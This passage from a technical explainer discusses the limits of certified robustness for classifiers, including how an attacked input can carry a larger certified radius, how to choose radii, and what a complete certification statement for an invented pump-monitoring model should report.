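They also warn that a certificate does not show that an input is unattacked, because an input that an attacker has already altered can have one too. For example, the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 labels (3, 1) "plus" with a certified radius of 1.6. If an attacker lowers the second coordinate to −4, the score becomes −12, and the label changes to "minus" with a certified radius of 2.4. The specification depends only on the first coordinate, so the correct label is still "plus", and the wrong label has the larger certified radius.

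An operator who sees only the altered input can't tell from the radius that anything is wrong. Cullen and colleagues add that the radii can help an attacker, who learns from them where adversarial examples can't be. They say only trusted users should see the radii. An attacker learns much less from a curve for a whole test set than from the radius of each input, so this objection is weaker against publishing curves.

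Cullen and colleagues discuss two replies. The first is that any certified improvement makes a model more secure, even if not fully secure. They accept this but expect certificates to produce "security theatre", because people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions. The second is that certification is still a tool for specialists, and later work can make it suitable for wider use. They answer that specialists also need to know the limits, and that managers without technical training may overestimate what a certificate covers.

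Their argument doesn't undermine the ordinary use of certified accuracy. If a model classifies an original input correctly and is certified at radius ε around it, an attacker who stays within ε can't change the answer. The operator can't check whether both conditions hold for a particular input, because the original is unknown, but C(ε) estimates how often they hold for inputs like those in the test set.

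### Decisions that a curve leaves open

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model still has to choose a radius, even when a paper reports a curve of certified accuracy against radius. If certified accuracy falls from 90% at a radius of 0.1 to 30% at 0.3, the model may be acceptable or dangerous depending on the required radius.

Developers also choose a radius when they train a model, before they have a curve to read. Bosman and colleagues trained their robust fully connected MNIST networks with perturbations of up to 0.2 or 0.3, and their CIFAR-10 and traffic sign networks with perturbations of up to 8/255. Smoothing similarly requires choosing a noise level, σ. A user who needs a different radius can see how these models perform at that radius, but not how well a model trained for it would have performed.

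The curve also doesn't show where it stops being meaningful. Past the radius within which the correct label stays the same, higher certified accuracy can mean that the model's prediction stays constant when it should change, as it did for the MNIST network with 87% certified accuracy at 0.4. Sun and colleagues encourage methods that do better at every radius, but this is good advice only for radii that preserve the label. A curve should therefore mark the radius at which the correct label, as judged by people or defined by the specification, begins to change, so that readers don't take results beyond it as evidence of safety.

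### A statement that someone can use

A certified result can support a decision only if it includes the facts that benchmark tables usually leave out. The example below uses an invented model that classifies a pump as normal or blocked from one pressure reading and one temperature reading.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Norm | ℓ∞, after dividing each input by its tolerance, so both can be wrong at once |
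| Units | Kilopascals and degrees Celsius |
| Radius | 1, meaning ±16 kPa and ±3 °C around the true values |
| Source of the radius | Sum of the error limits on the sensors' data sheets; no attacker considered |
| Evidence that labels are preserved | Engineers compared each box with the written definition of "blocked"; 40 of 1,000 boxes contained both correct answers |
| Share of inputs certified | 912 of the 1,000 test inputs, which excludes those 40; of the other 48, 17 had a known counterexample and 31 were undecided |
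| Failure probability | None from sampling, because the certifier uses interval bounds that allow for rounding |

If the certifier used smoothing, the last row would also need to include the number of noisy copies and α. With α = 0.1% per input, an average of up to one in every thousand attempted certificates could be wrong.

That probability is separate from the 8.8% of test inputs without a usable certificate and from the chance that a reading falls outside the radius. If the data sheets are right, no reading can fall outside the radius here, because the engineers added the error limits. If they had instead taken the square root of the sum of the squared limits, about 7% of pressure readings could fall outside the certified range, and the statement would have to include that figure too.
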